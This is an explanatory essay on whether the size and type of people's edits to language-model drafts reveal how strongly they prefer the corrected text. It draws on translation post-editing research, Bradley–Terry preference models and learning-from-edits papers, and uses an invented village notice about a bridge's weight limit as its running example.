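# Edit distance and edit type as measures of preference strength

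## What are the size and type of an edit, and what is a strong preference?

People who write with a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a request, often correct its output before they use it. They fix a wrong date, cut a paragraph, or change a phrase that does not sound like them. The original output and the corrected version form an edit pair. Developers value edit pairs because much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant relies on human preferences, meaning judgements that one text is better than another. An edit pair provides such a judgement without extra work, since people presumably prefer the version they took the trouble to make.

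It is less clear whether the pair also shows how strong the preference is, meaning how much better the person judging finds one text than the other. Somebody who rewrites half a page may have disliked the original more than somebody who changed one word, or may just be fussier. Researchers have looked for signs of strength in the size and type of the edit. They usually measure size as edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Edit type is the category of change, such as a factual fix, a deletion or a stylistic rewording.

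An invented example shows how the two properties can diverge. Suppose a model drafts this notice for a village website:

> The bridge on Mill Lane can carry vehicles of up to 35 tonnes. It was built in 1894 and is a popular spot for photographs. Drivers coming from the north should turn left at the church and follow the river.

Consider three separate corrections to it.

- Edit A is a factual fix. The bridge's real limit is 3.5 tonnes, and the editor changes "35" to "3.5".
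- Edit B is a deletion. The editor removes the second sentence.
- Edit C is a stylistic rewording. The editor turns the last sentence into "Anyone driving down from the north must bear left by the church, then keep beside the river."

### How a correction becomes a preference pair

Annotators usually express preferences by reading two finished texts and picking one. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, contrast this with post-editing, which means correcting machine-produced text (usually a translation) until it is fit for use. A post-editor creates the second text from the first, knowing that the new one should be better, so the preference is reliable "by construction". This matters in translation, where earlier work that they cite found pairwise rankings less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale.

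*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes a simple way to turn the pair into training data. Each training example contains the request, the original output and the edited version. A coin toss decides which of the two texts goes first, and a label of +1 or −1 records the edited version's position. Because the label records nothing else, edits A, B and C all give the same information, that the edited notice is preferred to the draft. A text that the editor left unchanged gives no preference, and such texts can be common. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, editors had changed nothing in 448 of 7,000 English–German training examples (6.4%) and in 5,263 of 9,290 English–Russian ones (56.7%).

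### Reward gaps, agreement and confidence

Many training methods connect these labels to a numerical scale through the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each text y has a reward r(y), a score for how good it is, and the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two texts with equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged.

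The most direct meaning of a "strong" preference is that one option is valued much more than the other. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) equates strength with the size of this difference and explains why it is useful to know. An assistant choosing between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic needs to know how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

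A single comparison cannot show how large the gap between two texts is. When the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to one comparison, the probability of the observed choice keeps rising as the gap widens, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. This is true whether the edit corrects the weight limit or swaps "at" for "by". Finite estimates come from many overlapping comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe a public chatbot arena where 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In preference training, each response typically takes part in only one comparison, so a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score texts, has to estimate each gap by generalising from other pairs with similar features.

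"Strong" can also refer to agreement, the share of judges who choose the same text. Sun and colleagues show when agreement and the reward gap are equivalent. They assume that every text has one true reward, that each judge perceives it with a personal bias, and that the difference between a judge's biases towards two texts follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one). Under these assumptions, the chance that a randomly drawn judge picks y₁ is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, so a reward gap of 2.2 corresponds to a 90% majority.

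Treating the fitted gap as a measure of preference strength assumes that the biases spread equally widely for every pair of texts, which seems unlikely. Nearly everybody would rather read "photographs" than "photgraphs", so a vote on the typo would be close to unanimous and the fitted gap would be large, though hardly anybody cares much. Readers might split evenly on edit B, which deletes a sentence, with photographers wanting it back and hauliers glad to lose it. The fitted gap would be close to zero even if some people on both sides felt strongly.

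A preference can also be strong in the sense that one judge is confident in it. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on choices between two options, interprets choice probabilities as one person's behaviour when facing the same problem many times, and uses response time as further evidence. People take longer to discover that they are indifferent than to recognise a clear preference. Confidence should therefore tend to grow with the gap between the options, but it also depends on what the judge knows. A villager who half remembers a sign reading 3.5 tonnes might hesitate over edit A for some time, even though it is the most important change to the notice if the memory is right.

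An edit pair normally comes from one editor who corrects the draft once, with no vote, no repeated choice and seldom any record of hesitation. The correction itself is the only further evidence of how strong the preference is. Its size attracts interest for that reason, and because people presumably don't spend effort on changes they care little about. Kaufmann and colleagues set a reasonable standard for indirect signals like this. They regard response times as noisy and confounded across annotators, so they use only the order of the times and compare them only within a group, such as one annotator's judgements. Edit distance could meet that standard without being proportional to preference strength, as long as larger edits went with stronger preferences among comparable edits.

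### Counting the edits

The standard edit distance is named after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in 1965. An algorithm computes it by filling in a grid in which each cell holds the distance between the first few words of one text and the first few words of the other. For each cell, the algorithm chooses whichever of three steps gives the smallest total. It can delete a word or insert a word, each of which adds one edit, or pair the next word of each text, which adds one edit only if the words differ. The last cell holds the distance between the full texts, which is nine for edit C. Seven words change ("Drivers" to "Anyone", "coming" to "driving", "should" to "must", "turn" to "bear", "at" to "by", "and" to "then", "follow" to "keep") and two are new ("down" and "beside").

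A raw edit count ignores length. In *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022) compare two pairs of strings. The strings in each pair are four edits apart, but they have five or six letters each in one pair and a hundred each in the other. They prefer to divide the number of edits by the length of the edit path, which counts unchanged letters as well as changed ones. The short pair then scores 4/7 and the long pair 4/100. Other normalised forms divide by the sum of the two string lengths, the longer length or the shorter length.

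Translation researchers use a variant called Translation Edit Rate. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) defines it as the number of word edits that turn a machine translation into a reference translation, divided by the average length of the references. Moving a phrase counts as one edit, whatever its length and however far it moves. If an editor moved the sentence about photographs to the end of the Mill Lane notice, that would count as one edit. Levenshtein distance has no move operation, so the same change would count as 12 deletions and 12 insertions.

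A good translation may use different words from an independent reference. In an example from Snover and colleagues' paper, a fluent sentence that lacks only the word "American" scores 4 edits over 13 words, or 31%. They therefore asked fluent speakers to edit the machine's output until it was fluent and had the right meaning, and then measured the distance between the output and the edited version. This measure is called HTER, the human-targeted Translation Edit Rate. On 100 Arabic sentences that two systems had translated into English, the average edit rate was 33.5% with HTER, compared with 49.6% with independent references.

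They also coached these editors to keep the number of edits low. Without coaching, they write, editors would do whatever took the least effort, such as copying an existing reference, and the score would be much higher. People correcting a chatbot's draft get no such coaching, so the size of an ordinary correction is better read as an upper estimate of how much the text needed changing.

Snover and colleagues kept the corrected text out of HTER's denominator because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their scores by writing long corrections. A village notice has no reference translations, so the table's HTER column uses the usual substitute, the length of the corrected version. The draft has 40 words, edit B's version has 28, and edit C's has 42.

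| Edit | Type | Word edits | HTER | Word edits ÷ draft length | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Factual fix | 1 | 1/40 = 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| B | Deletion | 12 | 12/28 = 0.43 | 0.30 | 60 |
| C | Stylistic rewording | 9 | 9/42 = 0.21 | 0.225 | 41 |

Every column ranks the edits in the order B, C, A. The driver of a 20-tonne lorry would put A first by a wide margin and might not care about B or C. So the ordering fails for this driver, even though it only has to hold for one person judging edits to one draft.

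This failure matters for any system that tries to minimise edit distance. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) define the cost of a response as the Levenshtein distance between it and the user's edited version, and they aim to minimise the total over many rounds. If distance is counted in words, an assistant with that goal would gain twelve times as much from dropping the sentence about photographs as from getting the weight limit right.

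Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, keep the two quantities separate. To score a pair of responses, they pass the reward gap through the logistic function, subtract one half, and divide the result by a sum of three terms. These are the edit distance, a measure of how much the two texts' probabilities differ under the model being trained, and a constant of 1. Distance represents all the differences between the texts, wanted and unwanted, while the reward gap represents the wanted ones. A difference in writing style between two answers to a factual question, for example, is unwanted. If the reward followed the lorry driver's preferences, edit A would score best of the three because it has a large reward gap and a tiny distance.

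### How the unit and the denominator change the numbers

The three Mill Lane edits keep the same order of size whether we count words, characters or subword tokens, but their relative sizes change. Edit B is 12 times the size of edit A in words and 60 times in characters, because A inserts one decimal point while B removes a 59-character sentence and a space. Gao and colleagues count subword tokens, the fragments into which language models split text. If a tokeniser keeps "35" whole but splits "3.5" into "3", the point and "5", edit A counts as three token edits, and B is only about four times as large if ordinary words stay whole. Snover and colleagues count each punctuation mark as a word, which changes the sizes a little, from 9/42 to 10/46 for edit C and from 12/28 to 13/30 for edit B.

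The denominator has a bigger effect on deletions. Under HTER, edit B is twice the size of edit C, but dividing by the length of the draft makes it only a third larger. HTER divides by the length of the corrected text, which a deletion shortens, so the deletion gets a higher score. Deleting the sentence scores 12/28, or 0.43, while putting it back scores 12/40, or 0.30. An editor who keeps only the first sentence of the notice scores 27/13, or 2.08, which is too large to be a proportion.

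The same deletion done in two passes scores less, with 0.43 for the second sentence and 1.15 (15/13) for the third, for a total of 1.58. A true distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Fisman and colleagues prove that dividing by the length of the edit path satisfies it when all edits have the same weight, and they note that dividing by the sum of the two texts' lengths, or by the longer or shorter length, does not. Scores on their measure never exceed 1, and keeping only the first sentence scores 0.675 (27/40).

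Real corrections show similar disagreements between measures. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, had professional translators at an insurance company correct texts translated from German, and reported both character edits and HTER. The machine translations into English and Italian needed almost the same number of character edits per segment on average (2.89 and 2.92), but HTER was 4.71% for the English and 3.81% for the Italian. HTER adjusts for the length of the text, unlike the character average.

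### Telling the edit types apart

The three types of edit differ in what they do to the content. A factual fix changes a claim to make it true. A deletion removes material without replacing it. A stylistic rewording changes the words but not the claims. "Deletion" is also the name of one of Levenshtein's operations, and edit B contains twelve deletions in that sense.

In practice the types occur together. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited model-written text to match their own style. They swapped "cozy" for "comfortable" and "assistance" for "help", added contractions, and removed em dashes and words such as "dive" that readers associate with language models. They also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One correction replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", which takes more word edits than either stylistic swap.

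The types can also overlap. If the Mill Lane bridge dates from 1849, edit B is also a factual correction. Edit C turns "should" into "must", which some readers would take as a change to the instruction as well as its wording. Sorting edits by type therefore requires a reader who knows the facts and has some idea of the editor's intent. Under professional translation standards, such readers also assign a severity weight. Edit distance doesn't help with the sorting, because changing "35" to "thirty-five" and changing it to "3.5" each count as one word edit, though only the second changes the value.

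## Why might a bigger edit reveal a stronger preference?

Correcting a text takes time and attention, so a person who expected to gain nothing from a correction would presumably leave the text alone. This gives a simple argument for reading preference strength from the size of an edit. Let U(y) stand for how much the editor values text y, and k(y, y′) for the effort of turning y into y′, both in the same units. An editor who weighs one against the other makes the change only if

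U(y′) − U(y) ≥ k(y, y′).

The effort an edit takes is a lower bound on the strength of the preference behind it. Somebody who spends ten minutes rewriting a notice must think the new version is worth at least ten minutes of work.

### A weak bound for cheap edits

If effort is proportional to the number of word edits, which is doubtful, the lower bounds on preference strength for the Mill Lane corrections, in units of one word edit, are 1 for edit A (the weight limit), 12 for edit B (the deleted sentence) and 9 for edit C (the reworded directions).

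The driver of the 20-tonne lorry might have been willing to retype a thousand words to get the weight limit right, but only one word needed changing, so the lower bound is 1. It would also be 1 for an editor who swapped "at" for "by" on a whim, so edit size can't distinguish the two people. The bound for edit B is more useful because it rules out an editor who hardly minded the sentence about photographs.

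Even so, a lower bound of 12 on one preference and 1 on another does not show that the first is stronger. To compare them, we also need an assumption about how much people gain from corrections of different sizes. Suppose the possible gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20, however much effort the correction takes. People make a correction that takes 1 unit of effort only when the gain exceeds 1, and those gains average 10.5. They make a correction that takes 12 units only when the gain exceeds 12, and those gains average 16. The bigger edits people make are then more valuable on average, because people skip big edits with small gains.

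This is probably the best general reason to expect bigger edits to reflect stronger preferences. It fails if easy corrections tend to have larger gains to begin with, which is plausible for wrong digits, wrong names and missing negations.

The same reasoning applies to the parts of an edit. The editor who made edit C could have stopped after swapping "should" for "must", which takes one unit of effort. Continuing to the full rewording implies that the other eight word edits were worth at least eight more units to this editor. An edit pair that contains both A and B has a total bound of 13, which doesn't show that a single word may account for nearly all of the gain.

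### What an unedited draft implies

An editor who leaves the draft alone puts an upper bound on their preference for each alternative they considered. For any such alternative y′, U(y′) − U(y) is at most k(y, y′), the effort of making the edit. The more effort an edit takes, the looser this bound is, so someone who keeps the sentence about photographs may still dislike it by up to 12 units.

An editor who leaves "35" in place as the weight limit most likely did not know the correct limit or did not read the notice closely. The reasoning would instead imply that the correct limit was worth less to the editor than the effort of typing one word, which is implausible. The upper bound covers only the changes the editor thought of. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015) builds this into its model of a user, who picks the best option from a limited set of alternatives. An unedited draft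 is therefore decent evidence about visible matters such as tone and layout, but poor evidence about facts.

### PRELUDE charges the assistant for the edit

In PRELUDE, a learning framework from Gao and colleagues, a writing assistant summarises documents or drafts emails for 200 rounds. It incurs a cost based on edit distance, which is zero when the user leaves a draft unedited. Gao and colleagues justify this cost on the grounds that a higher distance implies more effort by the user.

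The user's edits reflect a hidden preference that depends on the kind of document. For Wikipedia pages, for example, the user wants "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". The assistant has no access to this description or to the document's source. Its learning algorithm, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain each edit. It stores these descriptions and reuses those attached to the most similar earlier documents. If the edit distance is at or below a set threshold, CIPHER treats the draft as satisfactory and learns nothing new from the edit. A one-word correction to a weight limit could easily fall under such a threshold.

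GPT-4 played the user in the main experiments. It first checked whether the draft already satisfied the hidden preference, because it always changed something when simply asked to edit. Over 200 summaries, the total edit distance fell from 48,269 tokens without learning to 32,974 with the best version of CIPHER. For emails, it fell from 31,103 to 8,391. When the assistant had the true preferences from the start, the totals were 6,573 for summaries and 1,851 for emails. Edit distance therefore tracked how well the assistant knew the user's preferences, but this was almost inevitable because the simulated user edited for no other reason.

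A small test with people is more informative. Three people edited 20 summaries to fit a stated preference, some written by CIPHER and the rest by an assistant given the true preferences. The edits to CIPHER's summaries totalled 211 tokens on average, against 98 for the other assistant's. In a separate test with seven evaluators and 15 pairs of summaries, CIPHER's won only about a quarter of the comparisons with the better-informed assistant's. The summaries people preferred therefore came from the assistant whose work also needed about half as much editing. However, this compares two systems and does not show that a larger individual edit reflects a stronger preference. The 2024 paper on PREDICT, a rival method, criticised PRELUDE's way of evaluating assistants.

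Real users also edit for reasons that a simulated user with a style preference never has. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined notes that an AI product drafted from recordings of 30,000 medical consultations across the United States. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support, such as adding a finding that nobody mentioned aloud. The clinician may care a great deal about the addition, so the lower bound on the gain still holds. But a long addition of this kind is weak evidence that the draft was badly written, and the model could only have guessed the missing fact.

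### From edit cost to the probability of a preference

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* gives the link between editing and preference a mathematical form. A user who receives draft y in context x (the request and any background) turns it into y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y). With Δ(y, y′) as the edit distance, the expected edit cost of a text is the average over everything that users might do to it:

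c(x, y) = average of Δ(y, y′), with y′ drawn from q(y′ | x, y).

The paper then defines an ideal model. It minimises the expected edit cost plus β times a penalty for straying from the reference model, which wrote the original drafts. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The ideal model gives each text a probability π\* proportional to

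π_ref(y | x) · e^(−c(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability for the same text. The number β works as an exchange rate. If β is five words, then each five words of expected editing that a text saves make it about 2.7 times as likely, relative to the reference model.

The central assumption is the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x).

The equation means that the rate at which users edit y into y′, divided by the rate at which they edit y′ into y, equals the ideal model's probability of writing y′ divided by its probability of writing y. Suppose that 20% of people who receive the Mill Lane draft make exactly edit B, and 5% of people who receive the shorter notice add the sentence about photographs. The ratio is 4, so the ideal model must be four times as likely to write the shorter notice as the Mill Lane draft. The equation serves the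 same purpose for edits as the Bradley–Terry model does for ordinary comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry form follows from it.

Two events can produce a training pair that contains y and y′. Either the reference model writes y and a user edits it into y′, or the reference model writes y′ and a user edits it into y. The odds that y′ is the edited version are the ratio of the two probabilities. Leaving out x to save space:

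odds = [π_ref(y) · q(y′ | y)] / [π_ref(y′) · q(y | y′)]

= [π_ref(y) · π\*(y′)] / [π_ref(y′) · π\*(y)], by the balance equation

= e^(−c(y′)/β) / e^(−c(y)/β), because π_ref cancels

= e^((c(y) − c(y′))/β).

Odds of e^z correspond to a probability of σ(z), which gives

P(y′ preferred to y) = σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β).

The paper omits β from the last line, although it derives that line from a formula for π\* that includes β. The two versions agree only when β is 1. The difference matters because c has units. Suppose a draft needs 12 words of editing on average and its corrected version needs 1. With β equal to five words, the probability is σ(2.2), or about 90%. Without β, it is σ(11), which is above 99.99%. Counting characters instead of words would push it even closer to 100% without any change in preferences.

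### Expected editing is not the same as distance

The result has the Bradley–Terry form, with the reward of a text equal to −c(x, y)/β. The strength of the preference therefore depends on c(x, y) − c(x, y′), which is the amount of further editing that the correction saves, averaged over users. This can differ a lot from the distance between y and y′, so a bigger edit need not mean a stronger preference.

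Edit B shows that edits can be long even when people on average prefer neither version. Suppose half of the people who receive the full notice delete the 12-word sentence about photographs, and half of those who receive the short notice put it back. This sentence then adds 6 words to the expected edit distance of each version, so the gap is zero and the probability is 50%.

The paper's appendix illustrates the same point with a worked example. There are N possible texts, one of which is the best, and turning any text into a different one costs δ. From any starting text, the user moves to the best one with a probability a little above γ, and otherwise picks among all the texts at random. The expected cost of the best text is then γδ lower than that of the others. An edit from an inferior text to the best one has size δ, but the gap in expected cost is only γδ. An edit between two inferior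 texts has the same size and no gap. With ten texts and γ = 0.2, β must be about 0.16δ to satisfy the balance equation. The formula then gives the best text about a 78% chance of being preferred to any given other text, whereas using the full distance instead of the gap would give 99.8%.

If the version that users end up with does not depend on the draft they started from, then by the triangle inequality, starting from y′ instead of y can't reduce expected editing by more than the distance between y and y′. The reduction equals that distance if every editor would arrive at y′, but the balance equation excludes this case because it requires users to sometimes turn the best text back into a worse one.

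Edit distance is thus an upper limit on how much editing a change can save, whereas in the argument from effort it was a lower limit on the change's value. Both can be true of the same edit. For the lorry driver, correcting the weight limit is worth far more than the effort of typing one word, but it can save at most one word of editing. Because the model bases the reward only on expected editing, it undervalues this correction, just as an assistant that minimises edit distance does.

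### Two simulated users who want the same text

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* reuses the two writing tasks from PRELUDE, with the open model Qwen 3 32B as the user. A "strong" user edits the draft to satisfy every item in the hidden preference, while a "weak" user picks only some of the items each time. The best possible text is the same for both, since a text that satisfies all the items also satisfies any selection of them, but the strong user gets closer to it in a single edit.

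The researchers collected 20,000 edit pairs for summaries and 10,000 for emails from each kind of user. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the edited text. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains it to prefer the edited text to the draft. One method combined the two losses, and another switched between the trained models during use, favoring those whose drafts had needed less editing so far, with some allowance for models it had tried less. The table gives the average edit distance per round, divided by the length of the response, when the strong user edited the trained model's drafts, so lower is better.

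| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching by edit cost | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

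On summaries, the results of supervised fine-tuning depended heavily on how thoroughly the user edited. Training on the weak user's edits was hardly better than no training. The theory predicts this, because the method teaches the model to copy the edited text, and a partly edited text is a poor example. DPO needs only the direction of the change, and it did equally well with either user on emails and better with the weak user on summaries. The comparison is noisy, since there were only three runs of each experiment and the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until the researchers trimmed the output. With a different simulated user at test time, DPO's advantage on the weak user's summaries disappeared (0.78 against 0.77 for supervised fine-tuning).

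Two users who agree on the ideal text can still make edits of different sizes if one of them does more of the work. Large edits in a real product's logs might likewise come from patient users rather than users with strong preferences.

Every number in the table is an edit distance. The experiments assume that less editing means a better model, so they can't test whether distance measures preference. The paper also analyses a method that would learn to predict edit size and train the model to reduce it, which is the most direct use of size as a reward. The researchers did not run it because it was difficult to implement.

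### Corrections that only need to be good enough

Coactive learning, the framework of Shivaswamy and Joachims, does without distance altogether. The system offers a result, and the user responds with one that is somewhat better, though not necessarily the best. A correction to a machine translation is one of their examples. They call a correction α-informative if it captures at least a fraction α of the possible improvement:

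U(y′) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y\*) − U(y)),

where y\* is the best possible text and α lies between 0 and 1. A further term, the slack, allows for corrections that fall short or make things worse.

This changes the order of the Mill Lane edits. Suppose the lorry driver values the correct weight limit at 100, removing the sentence about photographs at 1 and the new directions at 0. The largest possible gain is 101. Edit A achieves 99% of that with one word, while Edit B achieves 1% with twelve. The required gain also depends on how bad the draft was, so an edit that would be a good correction to an accurate notice counts for little when the weight limit is wrong.

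The learning algorithm receives only the pair of texts, not α or the values of U. α appears afterwards, in the guarantee on the algorithm's performance. For utilities that are a weighted sum of known features, the upper limit on the algorithm's average shortfall is inversely proportional to α. Corrections that capture half as much of the possible gain therefore double the limit, but they do not stop the algorithm from learning.

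To check that ordinary behaviour yields valid preferences, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering questions with a search engine. They built a new ranking by moving the clicked results to the top. According to relevance judgements from five assessors, the new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks left the ranking unchanged. They note that a learning algorithm could discard those cases. PRELUDE, by contrast, records an unchanged draft as a success with zero edit cost.

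Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, applied the idea to language models of up to 13 billion parameters. They used the Bradley–Terry model to relate each correction to a difference in reward, and trained on the pairs with DPO. A second model, trained as an expert at the task, simulated the user. In one version it rewrote only the end of each response, as little as the last five tokens, and the learner still improved. In another it wrote a whole new response that was only slightly better.

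They also varied α directly in a smaller experiment on writing positive film reviews. Corrections with a higher α led to faster learning, though the method still worked at the lowest setting. The strength of a preference therefore affected how useful a pair was as training data, even though the algorithm had no access to that strength. The method also worked when some corrections were wrong. On summaries, more than 35% of the corrections were eventually in the wrong direction, yet GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's in 67.3% of cases, compared with 67.4% for error-free corrections. Because the expert model produced all of the feedback, these results show how a learner handles weak corrections, but not whether people's small edits are weak corrections.

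### Subtracting the effort

One model from robotics separates the effort of making a correction from the value of the result. A person may push a robot arm, for example to keep a cup lower over a table. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats the push as evidence about the task's true objective, which the robot doesn't know. Robots have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and gone back to what they were doing. The model assumes that the person weighs the value of the better movement against the effort of pushing. They may therefore stop pushing before the arm is quite where it should be, so a small correction doesn't have to mean a small preference.

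The idea carries over to text fairly easily. Suppose an editor chooses between leaving the draft as it is and making one particular edit, and the odds of making it are

e^(r(y′) − r(y) − λ · d(y, y′)),

where r is the reward, d is the number of word edits and λ is the effort per word. This is a noisy version of the lower bound. An editor whose gain exactly matches the effort makes the edit half the time, and smaller gains make it less likely without ruling it out.

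With λ = 0.2, a person who values the two versions equally would still make edit A 45% of the time, but edit B only 8% of the time. A person with a reward gap of 5 would make edit A 99% of the time and edit B 93% of the time. Seeing edit A therefore multiplies the odds of a strong preference over indifference by about 2.2, while seeing edit B multiplies them by about 11. The larger edit is better evidence of a strong preference, as the argument from effort suggests. After the smaller edit, the conclusion depends almost entirely on what one believed beforehand, and someone who knows that the edit corrects a weight limit would start from a very different belief than someone who knows only its length.

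Under the balance equation, a bigger edit does not by itself indicate a stronger preference. If an edit's length makes people equally reluctant to make it in either direction, that reluctance cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities, leaving only the difference in expected editing.

These figures hold only if each additional word takes the same amount of effort. But an editor can select and delete the sentence about photographs in a couple of seconds. If that takes no more effort than retyping two words, the chance that an indifferent person makes edit B rises from 8% to 40%, and the twelve missing words are almost as weak a sign of the editor's feelings as the decimal point.

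## Does edit distance measure the effort of editing?

The argument from effort treats edit distance as a measure of the work that goes into a correction. Translation researchers have long tested this, since agencies need to know what post-editing will cost them. They usually start from the three kinds of post-editing effort that Hans Krings distinguished in 2001, which Koponen (2012) explains in *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*. Temporal effort is the time spent. Technical effort is the physical work of changing the text, such as typing, cutting and pasting. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find the errors and plan how to fix them. According to Krings, temporal effort combines the other two, and cognitive effort is the decisive one.

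The three kinds of effort can differ for the same edit. Changing "35" to "3.5" in the Mill Lane notice takes one keystroke, but an editor who is unsure of the limit may spend ten minutes looking for the council's figure, far longer than it takes to delete the sentence about photographs.

Edit distance depends only on the first and last versions of the text, so at best it reflects technical effort. Even then, it counts the fewest edits that could turn one version into the other, which may be fewer than the editor made. The distance is zero if the editor types a ten-word warning and then deletes it, or checks every fact and finds them all correct. If the editor retypes a whole sentence but changes only two words, the distance is two. Edit distance can also overstate effort, because it counts a pasted paragraph as though the editor had typed every word.

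### Keystrokes, time and pauses

Studies that log the editing process show which kinds of effort edit distance tracks. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction*, Ahsan, Mujadia and Sharma (2021) gave ten professional translators 200 English news sentences averaging about 22 words. Each translator corrected machine translations of half the sentences and translated the other half from scratch. The researchers discarded the data of one translator, who had accepted 68% of the machine translations unchanged.

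For the other nine, HTER had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of keystrokes, 0.54 with time and 0.49 with the number of pauses longer than a second. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relationship.) HTER had almost no correlation with the average length of the pauses, or with the length of the first pause, before the translator started editing. That first pause averaged about 37 seconds, against about 8 seconds for later ones. Translators presumably spent much of it reading the source and the draft, and it lasted about as long whether they went on to change the draft a little or a lot.

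Keystrokes also include work that doesn't show in the final text. On average, 28% of translators' keystrokes during post-editing moved the cursor and 26% deleted something. One translator's keystrokes were 63% deletions and only 10% new text, which suggests that they habitually revised their own wording.

Similar records now exist for writing. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analyses 869 sessions in which people edited computer science abstracts, some written by human authors and some by a language model. The logs contain 236,033 timestamped edits, or about 270 per session. Researchers can use such logs to count false starts, which a comparison of two finished texts leaves out.

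### When a sentence looks harder than its edit count

Koponen looked for cognitive effort in sentences where translators' ratings of editing effort disagreed with the edit counts. A pre-neural system had translated the sentences, taken from English news, into Spanish. Three professional translators had rated how much editing each one would need, from 1 (retranslate from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing), and Koponen calculated HTER from the corrected versions.

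For 37 sentences, the raters expected to change about half of the text or more, but HTER was 0.33 or lower. Koponen compared these sentences with 37 others that had similar HTER but good ratings. The badly rated sentences averaged 40 words and punctuation marks, and editors moved 24% of their words, compared with 19 and 15% for the well-rated sentences. Within these two groups, ratings fell as sentences got longer (correlation −0.51) and as editors moved more words by two or more places (−0.53). Ratings had no clear relation to how many words editors replaced, inserted or deleted.

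The reverse mismatch occurred in 35 sentences, which had good ratings despite an HTER of 0.45 or higher. These sentences were short, and more of their edits corrected only the form of a word, such as an adjective's ending. Such errors are probably easy to spot and fix, even when there are many.

HTER counts a moved phrase as only one edit, so it gives little weight to the kind of change that went with the worst ratings. But the raters were predicting how much editing a sentence needed, and a bad rating may just reflect a poor prediction about a long sentence. Koponen also chose the sentences because the two measures disagreed, so the results don't show how often they disagree.

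Some differences between the drafts and the corrected versions were not obviously corrections. A few corrected sentences were missing whole clauses of the source, and Koponen could not always tell whether the editor had dropped them on purpose. In another case, the editor had added a conversion from miles to kilometres per hour that was in neither the source nor the draft. An accidental deletion adds to the edit distance without reflecting any preference.

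### How closely distance follows editing time

In *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), Scarton, Forcada and colleagues compared several measures with editing time. Five professional translators each corrected the same 1,047 passages, mostly single sentences, that 41 systems had translated from English into Spanish. A program recorded their time and keystrokes. The researchers divided the time by the number of words in the draft translation and checked how well each measure ranked the passages from quickest to slowest to edit. The measures included direct assessment, in which crowd workers had rated how well each draft conveyed the meaning.

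The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five translators. The middle column compares each measure with the time taken by the translator who did the editing, and the last column compares it with the average time taken by the other four. Higher numbers mean closer agreement.

| Measure | Same translator's time | Other translators' time |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.63–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
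| HTER | 0.58–0.71 | 0.45–0.62 |
| Direct assessment | 0.38–0.48 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Edit rate against an independent translation | 0.20–0.32 | not given |
| Time per word | 1 | 0.58–0.63 |

HTER is a fair but loose guide to how long a given translator took. A correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the ranking. If we rank all the passages by HTER and split the list in two, the passages with lower HTER took 53% as long per word as those with higher HTER, averaged over every possible split. A random ranking would give about 100%, and a ranking by the actual times gave 39%.

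In the last column, one translator's editing time predicted the others' with a correlation of only about 0.6, hardly better than HTER's correlation with editing time for most translators. Part of the time depends on who is editing, which no measure of the text alone can capture, so this correlation is a rough ceiling for such measures.

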